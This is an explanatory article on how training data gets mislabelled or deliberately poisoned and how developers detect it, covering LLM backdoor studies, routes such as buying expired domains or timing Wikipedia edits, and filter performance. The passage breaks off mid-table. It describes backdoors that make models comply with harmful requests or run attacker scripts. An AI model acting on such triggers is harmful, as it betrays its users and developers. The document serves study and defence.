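# Robustness of AI training to mislabelled and poisoned data

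## Kinds of corrupted data and what a loss value shows

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples. An image classifier trains on labelled pictures, while a language model trains on text and learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). If some examples are corrupted, meaning that their label or content is wrong, by accident or by design, the model may be less accurate or learn a behaviour its developer did not want. Research on robustness to corrupted training data looks for ways to find these examples, or to limit the harm they do, when nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

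Accidental mislabelling is common. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) puts the share of wrong labels in real datasets at between 8% and 38.5%. The highest share is in Clothing1M, a set of about a million pictures from shopping websites. Its builders labelled most of the pictures without looking at them. They searched the text around each picture for 14 garment words and, if exactly one appeared, used it as the label (Li and Zhu, 2024, *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*). The lowest share is in ANIMAL-10N, for which 15 students trained for an hour and then labelled photographs of easily confused animals, such as cats and lynxes or wolves and coyotes.

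Deliberate corruption is less well documented. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, but they showed that one would have been cheap. Deliberate corruption gets so much attention because a tiny amount of well-chosen error can change what a large model does, even though large models tolerate a great deal of random error.

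A developer can screen the data before training, choose during training which examples the model learns from, alter the training objective so that wrong labels do less damage, or examine the finished model. Many of these methods use the loss, a number that training already computes.

### The loss of one example and the loss of a run

Per-example loss is the training objective's penalty on a single example. For a classifier, it is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the label in the dataset. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. A model that assigns equal probability to each of ten classes has a loss of 2.3 on every example. For text, the same formula applies to each token, and a document's loss is the average over its tokens.

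The *p* in the formula is the probability the model assigns to the *given* label, whether or not that label is correct. Suppose a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", and a fairly good model gives "dog" a probability of 0.98 and "cat" 0.01. The loss is 4.6, which is high because the label is wrong. But a high loss only shows that the model gave the label a low probability. A correctly labelled photograph of an unusual breed can have an equally high loss, and a mislabelled photograph will have a low loss if the model has learned to predict the wrong label.

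Run-level loss is the average loss over a batch, the group of examples (often a few hundred) that the model processes before each parameter update. Engineers watch it as the training curve, but it is nearly useless for finding bad examples. If every example in a batch of 256 has a loss of 0.105, replacing one with the mislabelled dog raises the average to 0.123, a change that ordinary variation between batches could easily hide.

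The dilution is far worse in language-model training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the training tokens, in the training data of a model with 13 billion parameters. Even if each token in those documents had a loss 10 above the average, the mean loss over the whole run would rise by only 0.000016. A smooth training curve is therefore no evidence that the data are clean. To find corrupted examples by their loss, a developer has to record the loss of each example before averaging.

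A loss value is also specific to one model at one point in training. The same example might have a loss of 2.3 at the start of training, 4.6 after a few passes through the data and 0.01 at the end. This sequence is the example's loss trajectory, and some methods use its shape instead of a single value.

### Wrong labels that nobody planted

Label noise means wrong labels that no attacker planted. Its standard description is a transition matrix, whose entry *T*<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that an example of true class *i* gets label *j*.

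In symmetric noise, every wrong class is equally likely. With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, a picture of a dog keeps its label with probability 0.6 and gets each of the nine wrong labels with probability 0.044. Noise rates are not always comparable across papers, because some experimenters draw the new label from all ten classes, including the true one, so some "corrupted" labels are still correct. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) give the correction for this in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. At a nominal rate ρ over *N* classes, only a fraction ρ(*N*−1)/*N* of the labels is wrong, which is 36% for a nominal rate of 40% and ten classes.

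Human annotators rarely make errors like this. They confuse things that look alike, so a dog is more likely to be mislabelled as a "cat" than as a "fish", in an example from Song and colleagues. Pair flips are the extreme case, where all the mislabelled examples in a class get the same wrong label. In benchmarks built on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, experimenters relabel some 2s as 7s and some 3s as 8s. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they relabel some birds as planes. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) rates this kind of noise as harder than symmetric noise, because the wrong labels are visually plausible.

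The difficulty probably comes as much from the consistency of the errors as from the resemblance between classes. Baygorrea and Gomes use a version of pair flipping that ignores resemblance and moves each selected label to the next class number, so that a 3 becomes a 4. The errors within a class still follow a single pattern, which the network can learn. They keep the rate below one half so that the correct label stays in the majority within each class. Above that rate, the data alone would favour the wrong label, and only labels from a trusted source could show which one is correct.

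With instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the content of the individual example as well as its class. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) notes that a blurry X-ray is more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one. Similar examples therefore tend to have similar errors. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) introduces a way to produce such noise deliberately, by degrading images until another label becomes more plausible. In one case, a degraded image of a dog looks like a black cat. It is debatable whether "cat" is then an error, since it best describes what remains in the picture.

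Most experiments use synthetic noise, because the experimenter then knows exactly which labels are wrong. Symmetric noise is the easiest test available, so good results on it alone don't show that a method can handle other kinds. Li and Zhu object that the usual recipes for instance-dependent noise imitate the mistakes of neural networks, which differ from the mistakes people make. To address this gap, CIFAR-10N had paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, relabel CIFAR-10 by hand, so the human errors can be compared with the known true labels.

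For language models, the label is often a preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators pick the better of two answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they pick. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) attributes the noise in such data to the difficulty of the task, a shortage of experts and systematic differences between annotators. These differences make it harder to define a wrong label, because two careful people can disagree about which answer is better without either making a mistake.

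### Examples that someone planted

In all of these noise models, labels go wrong by chance. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) contrasts them with a malicious model, in which an adversary may return any label whenever there is an opportunity to corrupt one. Poisoning is broader still and means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change the trained model. The attacker may change an example's content as well as its label.

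The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. An availability attack makes the whole model worse. The crudest method is label flipping, which may require mislabelling a large share of the data and shows up in routine accuracy tests. A targeted attack changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs and leaves its other outputs unchanged.

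A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, the trigger. BadNets, the original demonstration from 2017, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to one target class. The trained classifier handled ordinary pictures correctly but put any picture with the patch into the target class. In the language-model version that Souly and colleagues tested, each planted document opens with ordinary text, continues with a trigger phrase and ends in random tokens. The trained model writes gibberish after the phrase and normal prose otherwise. Standard evaluations miss backdoors because the test inputs do not contain the trigger. The usual measure of a backdoor attack is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model shows the behaviour that the attacker wanted.

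Anyone who checks the labels can spot BadNets poisoning, because a stop sign labelled "speed limit" looks wrong. In clean-label poisoning, every planted example has a label that a human checker would accept. A clean-label backdoor puts the trigger on pictures that belong to the target class, and the network learns the trigger as another feature of that class. NIST notes that these attacks typically need more planted examples than attacks with false labels, but considers them the more realistic threat. In its malware-detection example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software supplies the label and the submitter can't control it.

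NIST defines an attack as clean-label if the attacker cannot set the labels. A checker would usually accept the labels in such an attack, but not always. For example, an attacker might replace the image behind a web address while the dataset keeps the old caption. The attacker has no control over the caption, but the new pair may still look absurd to a person. Here, "clean-label" means that a checker would accept the label, because that is what matters for detection.

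### What the attacker controls and what the defender sees

Claims about attacks and defences depend on what the attacker can change. The weakest attacker in the literature controls a few web pages. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Carlini and colleagues found that an outsider could have changed 0.01% of the images in either of two such collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, by buying expired domains for 60 dollars. This attacker needs no inside knowledge, but cannot change the captions or add addresses to the list.

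*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting backdoor examples, describes a malicious contributor who supplies part of the dataset and can alter the images in that part as well as their labels. The contributor has no control over the model or how the developer trains it.

The remaining route is through people the developer pays for answers. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack called RankPoison, in which an annotator deliberately flips preference labels. The resulting model gave unusually long responses whenever a prompt began with a certain word. Such an annotator can decide which text the training rewards without writing any of it. It is unclear how easily an attacker could get such a job. Souly and colleagues think attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but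 add that researchers have studied the practical side of this less than they have studied attacks through the web.

Yang and colleagues assume a defender who has the full training set, a free choice of model and training method, and a small set of examples known to be clean, 30 per class by default. The defender does not know whether an attack took place, how many examples it affected, what the trigger looks like or which class it targets. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by stage. Defences before training screen the dataset, those during training need access to the inside of the model, and those after training need that access plus a small clean set. A company that downloads a finished model has less to work with than Yang and colleagues' defender, because it has no training set to screen and no record of the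 losses on the training examples.

Two rates describe how well a filter works. The true-positive rate is the share of corrupted examples that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. Both matter, since corrupted examples are usually the minority. In a dataset of 50,000 examples, 500 of them poisoned, a filter with a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 2% catches 495 poisoned examples and throws out 990 clean ones.

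### Three loss patterns

Neural networks tend to fit regular patterns before random label errors, which is known as the memorization effect. Small-loss selection relies on this effect by training only on the examples with the lowest current loss, on the assumption that they are correctly labelled.

The assumption suits some kinds of corruption and not others. Sorted by what their losses do, corrupted examples fall roughly into three groups.

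| Loss pattern | Corrupted examples that tend to show it | Methods it favours | Methods it defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss stays high | Random label errors, early in training; random text | Small-loss selection; removal of the examples with the highest loss | For label errors, filters that read the loss only after the network has memorized them |
| Loss falls unusually fast | Strong backdoors, where a conspicuous trigger always comes with the same label | Filters that flag the examples learned first | Small-loss selection, which keeps these examples in preference to others |
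| Loss resembles that of clean data | Consistent mislabelling, such as pair flips and much instance-dependent noise; clean-label poisoning | Methods that use other information: trusted clean examples, the origin of the data, tests of the finished model | Any filter that ranks examples by loss, from either end |

Random label errors and strong backdoors require opposite filters. If a developer discards the examples with the highest loss, the backdoored examples remain, because the model learns them quickly. Discarding the examples learned fastest keeps the random errors and also removes many easy, good examples. A developer who doesn't know which kind of corruption is present therefore can't safely choose either filter.

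The table describes tendencies, and an example can move from one row to another during training. Given enough training, a large network will fit almost any set of wrong labels, so a randomly mislabelled example that had a high loss in the first few passes may have a loss near zero by the end. The loss on random text stays high unless the model memorizes the passage word for word, because nothing in the text helps the model predict the next token. In the documents planted by Souly and colleagues, gibberish follows a trigger phrase. The model can learn to produce gibberish after that phrase without learning which gibberish the documents contain, so it can acquire the backdoor while the loss on those tokens remains high.

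Wrongly labelled data can also have an ordinary-looking loss when no attacker is involved. In *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026), the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled images overlapped by 53% to 61%, and the overlap grew as the noise became heavier or shifted towards flips between similar classes.

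## How many corrupted examples it takes to change a model

A defence only has to remove enough corrupted examples that the rest do no harm. How many can safely remain depends on whether the errors are scattered or all teach the model the same thing.

### Random errors

Suppose 80% of the labels in a ten-class image set are wrong, and the errors are spread evenly across the nine wrong classes. Of 1,000 similar dog pictures, about 200 keep the label "dog", while each wrong label appears on about 89. "Dog" is still the most common label, so a network that learns the most common label for such pictures will classify them correctly. With only ten pictures, the expected counts are 2 and 0.9, and a wrong label could easily be the most common by chance. Training on a large set can therefore succeed at rates of random error that would make it fail on a small one.

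In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick and colleagues argued that image classifiers can tolerate a large number of mislabelled training examples. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues cited this tolerance as one reason developers had accepted web-scale datasets that nobody checks by hand.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of language-model training, uses text without labels, so random noise there means garbled text. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, studied noise from decoding errors and unregulated web content. They found that the model's loss on next-token prediction rose by much less than the share of noise in the data. They warn that noise may still worsen performance on later tasks, which does not depend on this loss alone. A general decline in quality is a different kind of harm from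 a specific behaviour that an attacker has chosen.

### Planted documents

The averaging that protects a model from random errors does not protect it from a backdoor. The planted examples all pair the trigger with the same response, and if the trigger is rare enough, no clean example pairs it with a different one. In that case, more clean data provides no examples that would counteract the poisoned ones.

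Researchers used to measure the size of pretraining attacks as a percentage of the data, often 0.1%. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, and the amount grows with the training set. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, large models would be the hardest to poison. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned data or the number of poisoned documents.

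"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes experiments on models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, all trained from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computation, so the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and on twice the usual amount, so the smallest training set had 6 billion tokens. Each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount was tested with 100, 250 and 500 planted documents at random positions, with three runs for each number, making 72 models in total.

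The planted behaviour was the gibberish backdoor described earlier. To measure it, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is low for fluent text and high for random tokens. The text was visibly damaged once perplexity rose by more than 50.

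With 250 or 500 documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger one.

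Clean data may do little to dilute the poison, or it may dilute the poison while larger models compensate by learning more from each example. The runs with half and double the data help separate these explanations because the model size stays the same. In both of the smaller models, the gibberish began after roughly the same number of planted documents, however much clean data surrounded them. So dilution seems weak, at least over a fourfold range of clean data.

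One hundred documents were only just too few to backdoor the larger models, and might have been enough in a slightly different set-up. Charts that Anthropic published with the study show that, in the runs with 250 and 500 planted documents, the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters began to respond to the trigger after about 100 to 125 of them, while the smallest model needed about 150 to 250.

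Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also determined whether models learned other behaviours. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that included documents that switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them in total when many fell in the same batch. This may be because the model needs a certain number of separate parameter updates to learn the behaviour, and each batch produces only one.

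They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage in which a developer adapts a trained model. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. In another, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo learned the switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, again across a hundredfold range of dataset sizes. But the number required depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. It was 20 at the highest rate they tried and 90 at the lowest.

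"Near-constant" therefore means that the number of corrupted examples needed hardly changes with the size of the dataset. It can still change with the behaviour, the stage of training and the training settings. The rule also doesn't cover every kind of poisoning. Some attacks depend on the share of the data that is poisoned, and in others clean data strengthens the poison, as a later section explains.

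### Larger models and more harmful behaviour

An attacker could want a model to do far more harmful things than write gibberish. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant vulnerable code or bypass a model's safety training, and that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that success with gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data.

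Released models also go through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent and may weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues imitated this in a simple way by training poisoned models to answer German questions in English, the opposite of the planted behaviour. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero. This was an easy case for the defender because the corrective examples addressed exactly the behaviour the attacker had planted.

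A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server when it encountered a trigger. One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to slip into the agent's input, and the other was an ordinary file path containing a company's name.

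An attack counted as successful on a prompt if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. The table gives the results after all post-training.

| Planted documents | Success rate after post-training |
|---|---|
| 250 | 0% at all three sizes |
| 2,500 | 0% to 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% (0.6 billion parameters), 20.8% (1.7 billion), 0.8% (4 billion), all with the rare string |
| 0.1% of the data, roughly 500,000 documents | At 4 billion parameters, 10.5% with the rare string and 92.7% with the file path |

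For this behaviour, 250 documents were far too few. This is consistent with the gibberish result, because Souly and colleagues measured success before any post-training. Hu and colleagues also used shorter documents, averaging about 200 tokens against 1,680 in the earlier study, so their 2,500 documents contained about as much text as the earlier 250. Neither study shows whether an attacker's success depends more on the number of documents or the number of tokens.

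The row for 50,000 documents suggests that the count alone does not determine the result, because the 1.7-billion-parameter model did far better than the 4-billion-parameter one. The larger model had two and a half times as much clean data, so dilution could explain the gap. But every result below 0.1% comes from a single run, and differences between single runs are weak evidence because repeated runs varied widely. For the 4-billion-parameter model at 0.1%, three runs with the rare string gave success rates from 3.8% to 20%.

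The two studies that followed poison through fine-tuning at several model sizes found opposite effects of size. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, with 0.1% of it poisoned, and the larger models were more vulnerable. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and found that larger models kept less of it. After clean fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters and less than 15% at 709 million. The difference may be due to the behaviours planted, though neither team tested this. Ordinary web text is full of opinions about Boeing and Airbus that compete with the planted ones, whereas clean data seldom contains a rare trigger.

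The largest model in this group belongs to *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English-French language models whose developers planted language-switching triggers. The triggers made the models with 8 and 24 billion parameters switch language more than 98% of the time. So a backdoor can work in a model almost twice the size of Souly and colleagues' largest. But the developers used 25,600 planted samples for each trigger, about a hundred times the 250 in question, so the result doesn't show how few are needed.

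### Routes into a training corpus

All of these experimenters put their documents straight into the training data. A real attacker has to get them there first.

Carlini and colleagues described two routes in 2023. In the first, which they call split-view poisoning, an attacker buys expired web domains, as mentioned earlier. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they examined. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. The remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does, and six of the ten datasets adopted it. However, checking hashes also rejects files with harmless changes, such as resized images.

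The other route, frontrunning, exploits datasets built from regular copies of a website. Wikipedia's official copying process goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit a page just before it is copied. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the copy would keep the false text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying pages in random order, or holding new edits back until trusted moderators have had time to revert the bad ones.

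Wikipedia is a tiny part of modern training data, at 0.067% of the documents in one recent corpus. Graf and colleagues therefore looked at the rest of the web, and in particular at public comment sections. They simulated the attack on stored copies of web pages, without posting anything, and estimated the chance of success at each step:

- 3.4% of about 182,000 pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the planted comments were still there after software had extracted the text from the page.
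- 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality.

Multiplying these together gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. To get 250 documents in, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, and Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million. They consider this feasible with automated posting. Advertisements did not work, because their content does not appear in the extracted text.

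Ordinary filters hardly distinguish poison from clean text. They discard 94.5% of the planted pages that reach them, leaving 5.5%, but they also discard 92.8% of pages with genuine comments. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training, which is more selective. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish type of poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims, which read like normal prose.

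The Poison Fountain campaign, which started in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to a practically endless supply of faulty training data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the data consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The project says on its website that it intends to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous source told the technology news site The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

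It is unclear how many sites have joined or whether AI companies can easily filter the material out, and there is no evidence that it has affected any model. The 250-document result is a poor guide to its prospects because the project, as described, is an availability attack with no trigger. The effect of its buggy code therefore depends on how much of it there is relative to the working code in the training set. If the bugs are varied, they may act much like random noise, which large training sets tolerate well, but the same mistake repeated many times would be more dangerous.

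### The share a filter has to catch

Suppose an attacker plants *n* examples and the model is unharmed if no more than *k* survive the filter. A filter with true-positive rate *t* leaves *n*(1 − *t*) of them, so *t* must be at least 1 − *k*/*n* to protect the model. The gibberish experiments suggest *k* = 100, because attacks with 100 planted examples failed at every model size.

| Planted examples (*n*) | Required rate if *k* = 100 | Required rate if *k* = 20 |
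|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99.8% |

Catching 60% of the poison is a modest goal for a filter, but the goal gets harder as *n*, the number of planted pages, grows, and the attacker chooses *n*. Each tenfold increase cuts the share that the filter may miss to a tenth. Graf and colleagues' filters, which catch 94.5%, would let 100 planted pages through if about 1,800 reached them.

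The value *k* = 100 comes from one experiment on one behaviour, in which the larger models were close to the threshold. It is too high for the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, where 20 examples were enough at the highest learning rate, and too low for Hu and colleagues' experiments, where 250 short documents had no effect on the agents. A developer knows neither *k* nor *n*, because both depend on an attack that may not have happened. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch almost all poisoned data.

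*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) gives another estimate of *k*, from an experiment on a small speech classifier. The researchers took about 85,500 one-second recordings, added a quiet clap to 5,407 of them and relabelled those "left". Without a defence, the attack succeeded 99.75% of the time. A filter that removed 70% of the poisoned recordings left about 1,600, and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. Another filter removed 99.6%, leaving about 23, and the success rate fell to 1.7%. When the researchers removed poisoned recordings by hand and chose how many to leave in, a few dozen were enough for the attack to work again.

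False positives are also a problem at this scale. A 260-billion-token corpus contains 260 million documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. A filter with a 1% false-positive rate would discard 2.6 million clean documents to remove 150 of the 250 planted ones. That may be acceptable, since developers already discard most of what they collect, but the filter would flag too many documents for people to read them all.

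A filter's removal rate on one attack may not carry over to another, because planted examples tend to resemble each other, so a filter may catch or miss them together. Thebaud and colleagues' best filter grouped recordings that sounded alike and discarded those whose label was in the minority in their group. It removed 99.7% of the poisoned recordings when the clap was at 10% of its original volume. At 50% volume, it removed 0.02%, and the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. The louder clap probably made the poisoned recordings so similar that they formed their own groups, where most recordings had the false label.

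## Screening the data before training

Screening happens before the model exists, so developers can examine only the data. They usually run the checks that need the least compute first, which leaves fewer documents for the more demanding ones. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this sequence for the web pages used to train OLMo 2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Simple rules removed pages that did not look like usable text, deduplication removed repeated pages, and a quality classifier scored the rest. Only the top 10% went into the training data. Such steps are mainly meant to improve the quality of the text, and any poisoned data they remove is incidental.

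### Records of where the data came from

A developer first has to decide which sources to accept. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance, *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to use authoritative sources where possible, and to record the data's origin and every later change in a signed ledger whose entries nobody can edit. Cryptographic hashes show whether a file has changed in storage or transit, and digital signatures show who made each revision. Before accepting a dataset, an organisation should check it for malicious or inaccurate material as far as it can, then sign the accepted version.

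These records reveal tampering that happens after someone first hashes or signs a file. They would expose an image that an attacker swapped after buying the expired domain that hosted it. But a file that was poisoned before it was hashed still has a valid hash, and so would a copy of Wikipedia that includes a false edit made just before the copying. The agencies also recommend that buyers ask suppliers to certify their datasets and models as free from known compromised data, though a supplier can honestly sign such a certificate and still pass on poison that nobody has found.

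The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. These organisations can often name their suppliers. A developer who trains on web data would lose most of it by accepting only authoritative sources. OLMo 2's code, for instance, comes from public GitHub repositories. Records can show which repository a file came from, but not whether its author is honest. The records are more useful after an attack is discovered, because the developer can then find and remove everything from the same source.

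### Duplicates, strange text and poor text

Deduplication removes exact copies and, with looser matching, near-copies. If an attacker pasted the same page onto 250 websites, deduplication would leave one copy. It does little against poisoned documents that share only a trigger. Two 1,000-token pages that share a ten-token trigger overlap by 1%, which may be less than the overlap between two unrelated pages with the same cookie notice.

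The main difficulty with deduplication is the computation it takes, since every document has to be compared in some way with all the others. *Olmo 3* (2025) drew a training mix of 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion, and built new software to deduplicate at that scale. It also used quality-aware upsampling, which repeats the documents with the best quality scores. A planted document that scores well could therefore appear several times in training even after deduplication removed its copies. It is unclear whether repeats of one document help an attacker as much as different documents do.

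A perplexity filter removes unusual text from the training data. Perplexity is the exponential of a language model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. The developer trains a small reference model on text of known quality, measures its perplexity on each new document, and discards documents that score above a threshold.

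A perplexity filter should easily catch gibberish. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a passage of random tokens has a perplexity of about 50,000 or more. A document that is half ordinary text, at a perplexity of 20, and half random tokens would have a perplexity of about 1,000, because averaging the losses gives the geometric mean of the two perplexities. But a false claim in fluent prose has an ordinary perplexity, so the filter misses it. The filter also discards good text that is unlike the reference text, such as poetry, dialect or lists of part numbers.

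Quality classifiers learn from examples of good and poor documents. OLMo 2 used fastText, a simple and very fast program that works from the words and short word sequences in a document. It can recognise vocabulary and style but cannot check whether a statement is true, so a false claim in the style of an encyclopaedia will probably score about as well as a true one.

A classifier that discards 90% of both poisoned and clean text still gives some protection against simple backdoors, because they depend more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. But it would discard fewer of an attacker's documents if they were written in the style it favours.

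### Language-model judges

Unlike the other filters, a language model can assess the content of an example. Doing this for trillions of tokens takes a lot of compute, but it is practical for fine-tuning, where a dataset may contain only a few thousand examples.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested a judge and three anomaly detectors on 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean examples of mathematics questions and answers. The poisoned examples were meant to make the fine-tuned model reveal questions that other people had contributed. Each one was a request for a question on some topic, followed by a sensible question, and contained nothing false, harmful or badly written.

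The researchers tried each detector on the instructions alone, on the responses alone and on both together. Including the judge, there were ten settings, and five caught no poisoned examples. The researchers scored the filters by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall (the true-positive rate), so a perfect filter scores 1.

| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
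|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD, a detector that learns what normal text looks like, on responses | 0.369 | 0.388 | 0.378 |
| CVDD on instructions and responses together | 0.136 | 0.143 | 0.139 |
| DATE, a detector trained to spot altered text, on instructions | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.038 |
| Language-model judge | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.024 |
| SIK, a detector that compares numerical summaries of texts, on responses | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

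The best setting caught about 38 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged about 65 clean ones. That leaves around 60 poisoned examples in the training data. Furukawa and Oprea had found that 50 were enough for an attacker to recover 8.84% of other people's questions almost word for word from one model, up from 2.38%. DATE's recall of 0.4 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers removed duplicate texts before scoring and many of the planted instructions were probably identical. The figures would fit a detector that caught two out of five distinct instructions.

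The researchers also gave the detectors information that a real developer would lack, by setting them to flag 2% of the examples, the true share of poison. The judge was at a disadvantage because its instructions covered relevance, safety, privacy and similar criteria, and the planted examples were acceptable on all of these. A judge told what attack to look for may do better, as a later section explains.

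All of these filters assessed only the text of each example, not who had sent it. Dozens of requests for practice questions from one account would look odder than a single request. A developer who keeps records of contributors could check for such patterns, although an attacker could spread the examples over many accounts.

### Confident learning

A developer can also check labelled data by comparing each label with a model's prediction. The obvious rule is to flag an example whenever the model's most probable class differs from the label. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) refines this rule to allow for models that are more confident about some classes than others.

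1. Split the data into several parts, four in their experiments. Train a model on all but one part and use it to predict the labels of the part left out, then repeat until every example has a prediction. These are out-of-sample probabilities, because each comes from a model that never trained on that example and so cannot have memorized its label.
2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the model gives to that class among the examples labelled with it.
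3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. Count the example in a matrix whose rows are the given labels and whose columns are these likely true labels. Leave it out if no class reaches its threshold.
4. Flag the examples that fall off the diagonal, where the given and likely labels differ.

Take nine photographs, three with each label. The numbers are invented.

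| Photo | Given label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Probability of fox | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Cat |
| 2 | Cat | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Cat |
| 3 | Cat | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Dog |
| 4 | Dog | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Dog |
| 5 | Dog | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | Dog |
| 6 | Dog | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 | None |
| 7 | Fox | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | Fox |
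| 8 | Fox | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | Dog |
| 9 | Fox | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | Fox |

The threshold for "cat" is the average of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10, which is 0.60. The thresholds for "dog" and "fox" are 0.70 and 0.50. Photo 3 is labelled "cat", but its probability of being a dog is 0.85, which is above the "dog" threshold, so the method counts it as a likely dog. Photo 6 is labelled "dog", and "fox" is slightly more probable. A rule that flags every photo whose most probable class differs from its label would flag it. Confident learning does not, because none of the photo's probabilities reaches the threshold for its class, so the method treats the prediction as too uncertain to overrule the label.

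| Given label | Likely cat | Likely dog | Likely fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 1 | 0 |
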